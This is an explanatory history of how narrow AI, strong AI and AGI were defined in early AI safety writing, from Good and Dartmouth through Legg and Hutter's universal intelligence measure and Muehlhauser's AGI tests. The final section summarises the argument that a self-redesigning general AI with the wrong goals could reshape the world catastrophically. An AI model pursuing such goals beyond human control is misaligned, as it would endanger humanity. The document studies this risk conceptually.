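# Narrow AI and General AI in Early AI Safety Writing: Definitions, Assumptions and Outcomes

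## Where the terms narrow, strong and general AI came from, 1956 to 2007

A narrow AI is a computer system that performs one task or a small family of related tasks, however well it does so. Chess engines and spam filters are examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could handle nearly all the cognitive tasks people can, though writers disagree on the exact definition. The two terms took on their present meanings in the early 2000s. The contrast is about as old as the field of AI, but for roughly fifty years writers used other names for it, and "strong AI" caused the most confusion.

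Writers on the risks of AI needed the contrast between narrow and general AI to answer an obvious objection. The AI that people could see in 2000 or 2010 recommended books, planned routes and filtered email, and few people could take it for a threat to humanity. The contrast let a writer agree and still argue that a later kind of system would be dangerous. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) makes this argument openly. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, surveyed the AI of his day in the opening chapter and judged essentially all of it narrow. He also described the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when trading programs selling to one another helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market, most of it only briefly. He called the story a digression, because the programs were not very intelligent and posed a different kind of threat from the one his book was about.

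If the danger lies with general systems and all existing systems are narrow, the argument needs some account of how general ones will arise. Bostrom claimed only that the classifiers, planners and search algorithms inside narrow systems might later serve as parts of a general one. Other writers assumed that AI would pass through narrow, general and superintelligent stages, each preparing the next. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a messy run of small improvements that would gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Yet he also wrote of machines "crossing the threshold of AGI", after which, he reported, many experts believe they could set off an accelerating process of self-improvement. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, partly because "narrow" and "general" are used to measure several things at once.

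### Breadth, level, autonomy and consciousness

Someone who calls a system narrow or general may have any of four properties in mind.

Breadth is the number of kinds of task a system can do. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, is quite broad, since the same model drafts letters, explains theorems and writes programs. Its early versions did many of these things only moderately well. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers at Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT among systems that equal or somewhat outperform an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

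A system's level is how well it performs its tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Level can vary oddly even within one narrow task. Bostrom mentions Dr. Fill, a crossword program that entered a human tournament in 2012. It perfectly completed the puzzle that people found hardest but got stuck on puzzles that involved spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally.

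Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction. The trading programs of the Flash Crash were neither broad nor clever, but they were highly autonomous, since they bought and sold faster than any person could follow. Another automatic program had to halt the trading.

Consciousness is the hardest property to illustrate, because there is no system that everyone agrees has it. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, shows why consciousness is a separate question. It impersonated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the patient's words into questions, and hardly anyone would now say that it understood them. Wilks (2019) recalls in *Danger Ahead With AI* that Weizenbaum still came to think the program was dangerous.

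So a system can have a lot of one property and very little of the others, and an argument about danger may depend on only one or two of them. The Flash Crash, for example, required autonomy and speed but not breadth.

### Learning methods and the intelligence explosion

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the method to early work on game-playing programs (*The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*). One early success was Gerry Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which reached championship level at backgammon in 1992 by playing against itself.

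Pretraining means training a model on a large body of data before anyone has a specific use for it, usually by having the model predict the next piece of text. Developers can then adapt the model to many purposes or use it as it is. Pretraining became important well after the terms narrow and general AI were established, and the people who coined them did not have it in mind.

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Bostrom's preliminary definition in *Superintelligence* includes the phrase "many very general cognitive domains". Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who was unconvinced by the book, explained why the definition needs the plural "domains". Computers have outperformed people in single domains, from arithmetic to chess, for decades, so a definition that required only one domain would include pocket calculators.

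The intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems can improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the standard argument for it in the mid-1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors would far exceed human intelligence.

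Good's definition demands complete breadth, but his argument relies on only one ability, designing machines. In 1951 he had put the threshold at that ability, guessing in a book review that a machine would cease to be man's intellectual inferior at about the point where it "could do its own programming" (reproduced in Stafforini's collection of quotations, *superintelligence*). So it was unclear from the beginning whether an intelligence explosion needs a general system or only a program that is extremely good at one job. A little self-modification is clearly not enough, since Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which won the US championship of a naval war game in 1981 and 1982, had rules for changing its own rules and did not set off an explosion.

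*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) is only partly a warning. It begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its famous passage calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

### Dartmouth and the General Problem Solver

Turing wrote about intelligent machines before the field had a name. In a 1948 paper, he considered imitating a whole person, including sensors and limbs, but decided that the equipment of the day was not up to it. He kept that aim but proposed starting with narrower problems, mainly games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics.

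The name "artificial intelligence" came with a proposal dated August 31, 1955, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their list of problems included using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves, and they thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Brooks notes that they never defined intelligence. They also didn't need the word "general", because their conjecture already covered every feature of intelligence.

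Allen Newell and Herbert Simon added four pages to the proposal. With Cliff Shaw they built the Logic Theorist, which proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. With their next program, the General Problem Solver, they deliberately tried to build in breadth. A user described a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of operators (the moves the problem allows). The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operator that reduced that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be used, the program made meeting its conditions a subgoal and ran the same procedure on that. The procedure was not specific to logic or puzzles, so a single program could attempt both.

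Bostrom says the General Problem Solver could in principle solve a wide range of formally specified problems. A person had to specify each problem first, which is often the harder part of the work. Methods that rely on search also run into the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every added step. Bostrom gives the example of a simple logic with five axioms and one rule of inference, where a program looks for proofs by trying every sequence. Finding a five-line proof means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, which is easy for a computer. Finding a fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no supercomputer could get through. The General Problem Solver reduced the search by choosing operators according to the difference they reduce, but not enough for hard problems, so it could accept a much wider range of problems than it could solve.

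Its makers were optimistic anyway. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a short online history, quotes a 1958 paper in which Newell and Simon predicted that machines would, in a visible future, handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They were predicting breadth almost forty years before the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence".

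Researchers then worked on one task at a time. They built small programs for "microworlds", simplified settings such as a table of toy blocks, to refute claims that no machine could ever do some particular thing. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the field as taking up one task after another, first with crude programs and then with successive refinements. For the commercial expert systems of the 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge down as rules, one subject at a time. The small systems were of little benefit, and the large ones were expensive to build and keep up to date. One critic, whom Bostrom quotes, saw in the field's history "very limited success in particular areas", followed each time by failure to reach the broader goals that the success had hinted at. The term narrow AI, which came into general use later, reflects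 the same complaint.

### Chess as a signpost

Chess seemed to offer a way round the problem because, although it is a single task, many researchers thought a machine would need nearly every other intellectual ability to play it well. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good still held a similar view in 1976, when he suggested that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultraintelligence very close.

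The reasoning was sensible. A great human chess player seems to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly, make ingenious deductions and perhaps model the opponent's thinking, and these abilities would be useful far beyond chess. If grandmaster play required these abilities, a machine that played at that level would have them, and chess could stand in for general intelligence.

Deep Blue met the test without having general intelligence. It ran a special-purpose search algorithm on very fast processors. According to Distillations magazine, it simulated millions of possible moves and their consequences, where a human player might rely on experience or a gut feeling. Kasparov claimed to have glimpsed real intelligence and creativity in some of its moves. But the method did not transfer to anything else, and Bostrom wrote of a machine built this way, "It plays chess; it can do no other." The mistake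 was to assume that a task that requires general intelligence in people must also require it in machines.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes McCarthy on the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy accepted the comparison but added that chess requires some intellectual mechanisms and not others, and he complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding. On that view, chess was a decent object of study but a poor measure of the field's progress.

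Later writers used Deep Blue as their standard example of a narrow system, but people still looked for a task that would signal general intelligence. Bostrom reported in 2014 that researchers often regarded full understanding of natural language as "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence. They reasoned that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would in all likelihood already have an AI that could do everything else, or be very close to having one. People had argued the same way about chess. The argument was stronger for language, since ordinary conversation can turn to any subject, but it too held only if no special-purpose method could do the job.

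### Searle's strong AI

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from a different debate. The philosopher John Searle introduced them in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an unofficial compilation), so a computer with the right program literally understands things.

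Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. When slips of paper with Chinese writing come in, he looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes the results back. People outside think the answers come from a native speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program, because it too only follows rules about shapes. Critics have replied that the understanding might belong to the man, rulebook and room together, and philosophers still argue about it.

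Strong AI in Searle's sense does not depend on the range of tasks a machine can do. He assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly. The program he mainly had in mind, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, was narrow and answered questions about short stories. If it had really understood those stories, it would have been a case of strong AI despite doing only one small task. A machine that did every job without understanding anything would not support strong AI in his sense.

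### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud asked what would happen to the balance of power if states acquired machines that could build copies of themselves, and he treated AI as a second technology that could lead to the same dilemmas.

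Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain and can learn general knowledge and reason with it. It also had to be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a person's mind. For him, the important point was that such systems could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. He said they need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

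The danger Gubrud saw came from machines that followed orders. He argued that people had limited how fast states could arm during the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Without them, a state has a military machine that it can order into action "without delay or resistance", which puts its rivals under pressure to build faster and perhaps to strike first. The argument depends on generality because a single job that still required a person would slow the whole machine down to human speed. However, a set of narrow systems that together covered every job might do just as well, a possibility Gubrud did not discuss.

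Gubrud also thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast processors, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He wrote that AI would realistically take varied and unexpected forms and end up "bypassing human equivalence". So the earliest known definition of AGI came from someone who doubted that there would be a distinct human-level stage, which fits poorly with the stepwise route. Gubrud discussed the intelligence explosion, drawing on the writer Vernor Vinge, but his main worry was an arms race between governments. AI researchers took no notice of the paper for years.

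### One phrase with two meanings

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, popularised another vocabulary. In 2005 he defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" and strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". Taken literally, his definition of narrow AI excludes a chess program that plays badly. Most later writers have dropped the requirement for human-level performance and call any single-task system narrow. More significantly, Kurzweil changed "strong" from Searle's term for a claim about minds to a term for a range of abilities, and changed its opposite from "weak" to "narrow".

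Others used the pair in ways that matched neither. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher of the older generation, complained that concern for respectability had pushed his colleagues towards "weak AI", by which he meant aids to human thought, and away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. When Bostrom quoted this in 2014, he added a note that Nilsson's "strong AI" meant AGI.

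Bess's title, *Plan B for Strong AI*, could mislead a reader who knows the phrase "strong AI" from Searle and expects a discussion of machine minds. Bess's subject is AGI, and whether anyone could guarantee in advance that such machines would be stable and obedient. Searle's Chinese room argument, even if sound, would not rule out the danger. It would show that a machine could behave exactly as though it understood without understanding anything, and Gubrud's automated war machine requires only the behaviour. Similarly, a machine that could do every human job would be strong AI as Kurzweil defined it, but that alone would not show that it had a mind.

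### The choice of "artificial general intelligence"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran into this problem around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection of papers they were editing on how to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial. It also didn't fit his own work well, because he was also applying machine learning to genomics data, which was real AI of a different kind.

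Goertzel had several reasons for not using "strong AI". *Who coined the term "AGI"?* explains that its usual opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built existing systems, since a system like Deep Blue was strong at chess. Kurzweil had avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel objected in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*, that those two words are not opposites. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning from Searle, though that meaning had become unclear, and Goertzel himself summarized it in two different ways. The essay describes strong AI as the thesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. In the interview, he described it as the thesis that digital computers could be truly conscious. Both differ from Searle's claim that the right program is enough to make a mind.

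So Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and they considered "broad AI" and "wide AI", among others. In the essay he credits "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind. In the interview he says it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher. Pei Wang, a contributor to the book, preferred "general artificial intelligence", but the others disliked the initials. AGI appealed partly because it echoed the *g* factor, the "general intelligence" that psychologists infer from the fact that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. None of them knew of Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel heard about only some years later.

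The book *Artificial General Intelligence* carries a 2007 copyright date from its publisher, Springer, and that is the best year to cite, though other sources give earlier ones. Goertzel gives 2005 in his essay and says in the interview that he thinks it was 2005, but he was relying on memory some years later. A 2011 paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky dates it to 2006, which would fit a book printed late that year and dated for the next, a common practice among publishers. Whatever the exact date, Goertzel and his correspondents had settled on the term several years before the book appeared.

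According to the same compilation of definitions, the account of AGI associated with the book describes systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve new ones that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The systems must also have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". The account contrasts them with narrow AI, meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and puts most AI work of the time in that group. Autonomy thus entered the idea of AGI along with breadth. A system that could do almost anything when asked, but never acted on its own initiative, would not meet this definition but might well meet Gubrud's.

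The new name was a criticism of the rest of the field, and people in the field took it as one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it caught on with researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called the term "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems, though work on some of those problems later advanced machine intelligence. Brooks denied that the field had ever lost the goal. He wrote that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in general human intelligence, however narrow their results looked, and that the new label misled journalists into thinking a serious push had only just begun.

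The Dartmouth proposal shows that Brooks was right about the founders. He was also right that the community using the label was small, since he counted only 47 papers in its journal over about ten years. But Nilsson, who had been in the field nearly as long as anyone, thought many of his colleagues had given up on the larger aim. And counting papers in one journal misses people like Legg, who took the idea into a company.

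Goertzel himself never much liked the name "artificial general intelligence". He thought "artificial" suggested a tool, and he hoped for something more. "General" was too strong, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality is a matter of degree. "Intelligence" was also a problem, since Legg and a colleague had collected more than seventy definitions of it.

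## How early safety writers defined general intelligence, 2000 to 2014

Most of the definitions in Legg's collection are little help in deciding whether a machine is intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky reviewed them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. In 2000 he had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He dismissed 53 of the 71 definitions, those from dictionaries and psychologists, as "mere black boxes containing human parts". They explained intelligence in terms of human abilities that themselves needed explaining. He found the other 18, by AI researchers, more useful.

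Safety writers also had a practical reason to define AGI, because people could easily dismiss a warning about it if nobody could explain what it was. When asked when human-level AI would arrive, some AI researchers replied that the question made no sense. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, quoted several of them in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* in June 2013. One of them, Pat Hayes, a past president of AAAI, the main American association for AI research, did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion.

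### Efficient cross-domain optimization

On October 28, 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He used "optimization" to mean steering the future towards outcomes that a system prefers. Deep Blue did this only in chess, where it steered games against Kasparov towards its own victory. A cross-domain optimizer can do it in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones.

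The word "efficient" means that a system's intelligence depends on the resources it needs as well as the results it achieves. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later summary of the post, describes intelligence as optimization power divided by those resources, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. Yudkowsky's example was biological evolution, which works across many domains and designed both the bee and the beaver. He rated it as extremely stupid because it needed millions of real experiments where an engineer could think the problem through.

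Muehlhauser adopted the idea as MIRI's working definition, phrasing it as "optimization power divided by resources used". He wanted to judge systems by performance alone. He argued that, in practice, people mostly care whether an AI can replace human workers or improve itself without help, however it works internally. A measure of performance also puts insects, people and computers on one scale.

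The division by resources is questionable. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already argued against making efficiency part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The ratio can also be badly misleading about danger. Suppose one system achieves 10 units of optimization with one computer and another achieves 1,000 units with 1,000 computers. The first is ten times as efficient, but the second can change the world a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky accepted that a system's raw impact depends on its optimization power, not divided by resources. Efficiency still matters for forecasting, since an efficient system may have more to gain from extra hardware.

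### Bees, beavers and the best human minds

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter published in 2014 after several years in draft, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained generality by comparing programs with animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do the other's work, while a person can learn to do both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky likened the AI programs of the day to the bee and the beaver, since the chess program Deep Blue could not play checkers.

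The comparison is about breadth, particularly in learning, so it holds even though a person who copies a beaver may well build a worse dam. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, because people are plainly better at some cognitive tasks than at others. They claimed only that it applies much more widely than other animals' intelligence does.

Bostrom set firmer thresholds in *Superintelligence*. For human-level machine intelligence, he used a definition from surveys of experts: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He measured superintelligence against the best human minds, across cognitive domains rather than professions. His earlier writing had listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains.

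Bostrom also described three kinds of superintelligence. The first is a mind like ours that runs much faster, and the second is a mind of higher quality. The third, which he called collective superintelligence, is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A superintelligence, by his definition, therefore does not have to be a single mind.

None of these definitions specifies how to count domains or how much weight each should get. Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote that one could choose a standard set of goals and environments and weight them by human concerns. Science would then count for more than abstract painting, and success in our solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole. Legg and Hutter had already proposed a weighting that did not depend on human concerns.

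### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg was a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of ideal agents. In a short 2005 paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter reduced the expert definitions to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they explained at length how to turn it into a formula.

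Legg and Hutter used the standard reinforcement learning setup, in which an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. The player should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter relied on rewards because a machine might not understand an explanation of its goal, just as a dog cannot understand a trainer's explanation of a trick.

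Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
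- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ tells us to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, since a short program can print it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

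Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the sensible answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent in an unfamiliar environment constantly has to make such guesses, and the weighting gives it a higher score if it favors simple explanations. Legg and Hutter also could not have weighted all environments equally, because there are infinitely many.

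In a toy example of the sum with four environments, the specialist gets full reward in the simplest environment and none in the other three, while the generalist gets 0.6 in all four.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist adds | Generalist adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
| D | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0375 |
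| Total | | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0.4875 |

The specialist scores higher even though it fails completely in three of the four environments. Universal intelligence weights skills rather than counting them, so a narrow agent can beat a broad one if its single skill carries enough weight. But the generalist would win if it raised its reward from 0.6 to 0.62, and a specialist in D would score only 0.0625. An agent with a single skill can score at most 0.5, because a program has at least one bit, so a higher score requires some breadth.

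Real specialists score much lower than the one in the table, because their tasks are complicated. If the shortest description of chess took 500 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10^(−151), to a program's score. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, because the simple program can profit from simple patterns in almost any environment. It records which actions have led to reward after which observations, and takes the best recorded action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise.

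That ranking suits the purpose of the measure, but it also gives very small weights to driving, conversation and running a company, because they are complicated too. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggested that some machine learning programs might score almost as well.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Hutter had defined AIXI earlier, and the two derived the measure from it. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it observes, and gives simpler ones more weight. At each step it drops or downgrades explanations that fit its experience badly, considers every possible future under the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

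Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents with some prior knowledge of the Earth can outperform AIXI there. Although AIXI is as general as the mathematics allows, Hibbard writes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car it controlled, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would drive the car better than AIXI but do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

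### Uncomputability and the reference machine

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason, and even if it were computable, its search through all possible futures would take far too much computation to run.

Legg and Hutter replied that they had offered a definition, which didn't have to serve as a practical test. They compared it with randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of regularities even though no one can check a sequence for all of them. If we defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, they suggested trying an agent on a large sample of computer-generated environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts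 a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to grade letter-sequence puzzles and got sensible results when people took the test.

The dependence on the reference machine is more serious. A reference machine is a little like a programming language, and an environment that takes one bit to describe in one language may take three in another. If a different machine described A in three bits and B in one, the specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 while the generalist's stayed at 0.4875, so the generalist would rank higher. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could happen, but noted that the change in complexity never exceeds a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

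Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can determine how AIXI behaves. Their main construction takes an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing, and chooses the reference machine so that AIXI starts with a strong belief that any departure from the policy leads to "hell", an environment with no further reward. As long as the policy brings in some reward, AIXI follows it and never discovers that hell does not exist. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third one right, this AIXI gets a third of them right for as long as it runs, which is worse than guessing at random.

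An AIXI built this way can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" reference machine that would exclude these rigged ones. Requiring easy translation to and from an ordinary machine would not exclude them, because a machine rigged to make AIXI keep to its policy until its expected reward falls to 1 percent needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore had designed an exploring agent that in the long run performs well, on average, with any reference machine. But it has to try actions that it expects to be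 dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward, and it can meet its standard of success by falling into a trap where no better action is available.

These results rule out a neutral ranking of all possible agents, at least until someone finds a natural machine. They do less to weaken the looser idea that safety writers took from Legg and Hutter, that generality is a matter of degree and concerns achieving goals. Muehlhauser's suggestion of weighting environments by human concerns was openly not neutral, and was probably more useful for judging what a system could do to us.

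### The Kludge AI

Google's head of research had described a "combination hypothesis", that a system becomes intelligent if engineers combine enough good components and users keep giving it feedback. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (August 2013), Muehlhauser imagined that this approach might produce a "Kludge AI", a single system clumsily assembled from many of the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few.

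Muehlhauser admitted that the same is roughly true of people, who are bad or average at most things and far above average at a few. Extra hardware would improve many of the Kludge AI's abilities at once, so they would rise and fall together, much as human scores on different mental tests do. But the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to solve arbitrary new problems or use what it had learned in one domain to do better in another, the two abilities he considered the marks of general intelligence.

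Legg and Hutter had similarly argued that a computer could get a respectable score on an IQ test by using one algorithm for number sequences, another for shapes and another for verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. The tests work on people because we can assume that no person has only these narrow skills.

Muehlhauser's argument shows that a bundle of narrow programs need not be general, but it doesn't rule out that one could be. He seems to have known this, since he wrote that the Kludge AI would not "(yet)" have general intelligence. Brian Tomasik wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that he had come to think narrow AI and brains differ only in degree. He found it plausible that broad AI could emerge from narrow AI if people stitched the parts together "in the right ways".

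A system that could choose which parts to use on an unfamiliar problem, pass results between them and learn from the outcome would be doing what Muehlhauser said the Kludge AI could not. Such a system could count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition. They were willing to call even a huge table of stored answers intelligent if it performed well in enough environments.

### Four tests for AGI

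In the same MIRI post, Muehlhauser listed four tests that might show AGI had arrived, ordered from what he thought was easiest to hardest.

The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Luke Muehlhauser used the version for a $100,000 prize offered by Hugh Loebner. The prize's exact rules did not yet exist, but roughly, a program would have to convince half the judges that it was human in a free conversation of 30 minutes, while also interpreting sound and pictures. Legg and Hutter thought such tests measured humanness more than intelligence, since a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. They mention a person who failed a Turing test because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

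Goertzel and colleagues proposed the coffee test, in which a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. It must find the machine and the coffee and figure out what the buttons do. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot. Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do, and gets a degree.

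Nilsson's employment test requires AI programs that could completely automate economically important jobs. He asked for the ability rather than actual automation, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Muehlhauser suggested a standard list of jobs with an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. He conceded that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all, but he expected an AGI to train itself in each skill far faster than a person could.

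Muehlhauser preferred the employment test, but it doesn't fit his own account of generality very well. A Kludge AI with one excellent program for every job on the list would pass, but it couldn't do a new job, which is the weakness he had in mind. Testers could avoid this problem by choosing the jobs only after the system was finished and giving it time to learn them.

Muehlhauser was cautious about all four tests, partly because researchers had been wrong about chess. Newell and his colleagues had acknowledged in 1958 that there might be some trick to chess, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg. Muehlhauser gave self-driving cars as a newer example. He wrote that in the 1960s he might well have taken a car as capable as Google's for a sign of AGI, since it has to act on its own, at speed, in a complicated and uncertain world. Google built its car using what he called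 "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand. A robot maker might find a similar shortcut for the coffee test.

In June, Muehlhauser defended the use of vague definitions by pointing to self-driving cars. People had been talking about them since the 1930s without settling what counted as one. A car that followed a buried cable might qualify, or the vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 percent of the trip. Engineers still made progress, and Muehlhauser thought that work on AGI could also go ahead with a rough definition. He expected to replace his own within twenty years.

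### From general to dangerous

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained why generality should worry an engineer. Designers make an ordinary device safe by imagining what could happen to it. Toaster designers think about bread and heat, but if someone puts cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire. Deep Blue's behaviour was harder to foresee. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they could have chosen themselves would not have beaten Kasparov. But they could be confident that its moves would tend towards a win, and they knew it would act only on a chessboard.

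Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a general system would act in thousands of contexts, some of which no person had ever encountered, so its designers could not list the right behaviour for each. The designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming people, and then verify what the system was trying to do.

This is a good argument that general systems are harder to make safe than narrow ones, but it takes several more steps to conclude that they could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky supposed that an AI might redesign itself repeatedly, as Good had described, or run faster. A mind a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Human intelligence has reshaped the planet, and a greater intelligence could reshape it more. If such a system had the wrong goals, humanity might not survive.

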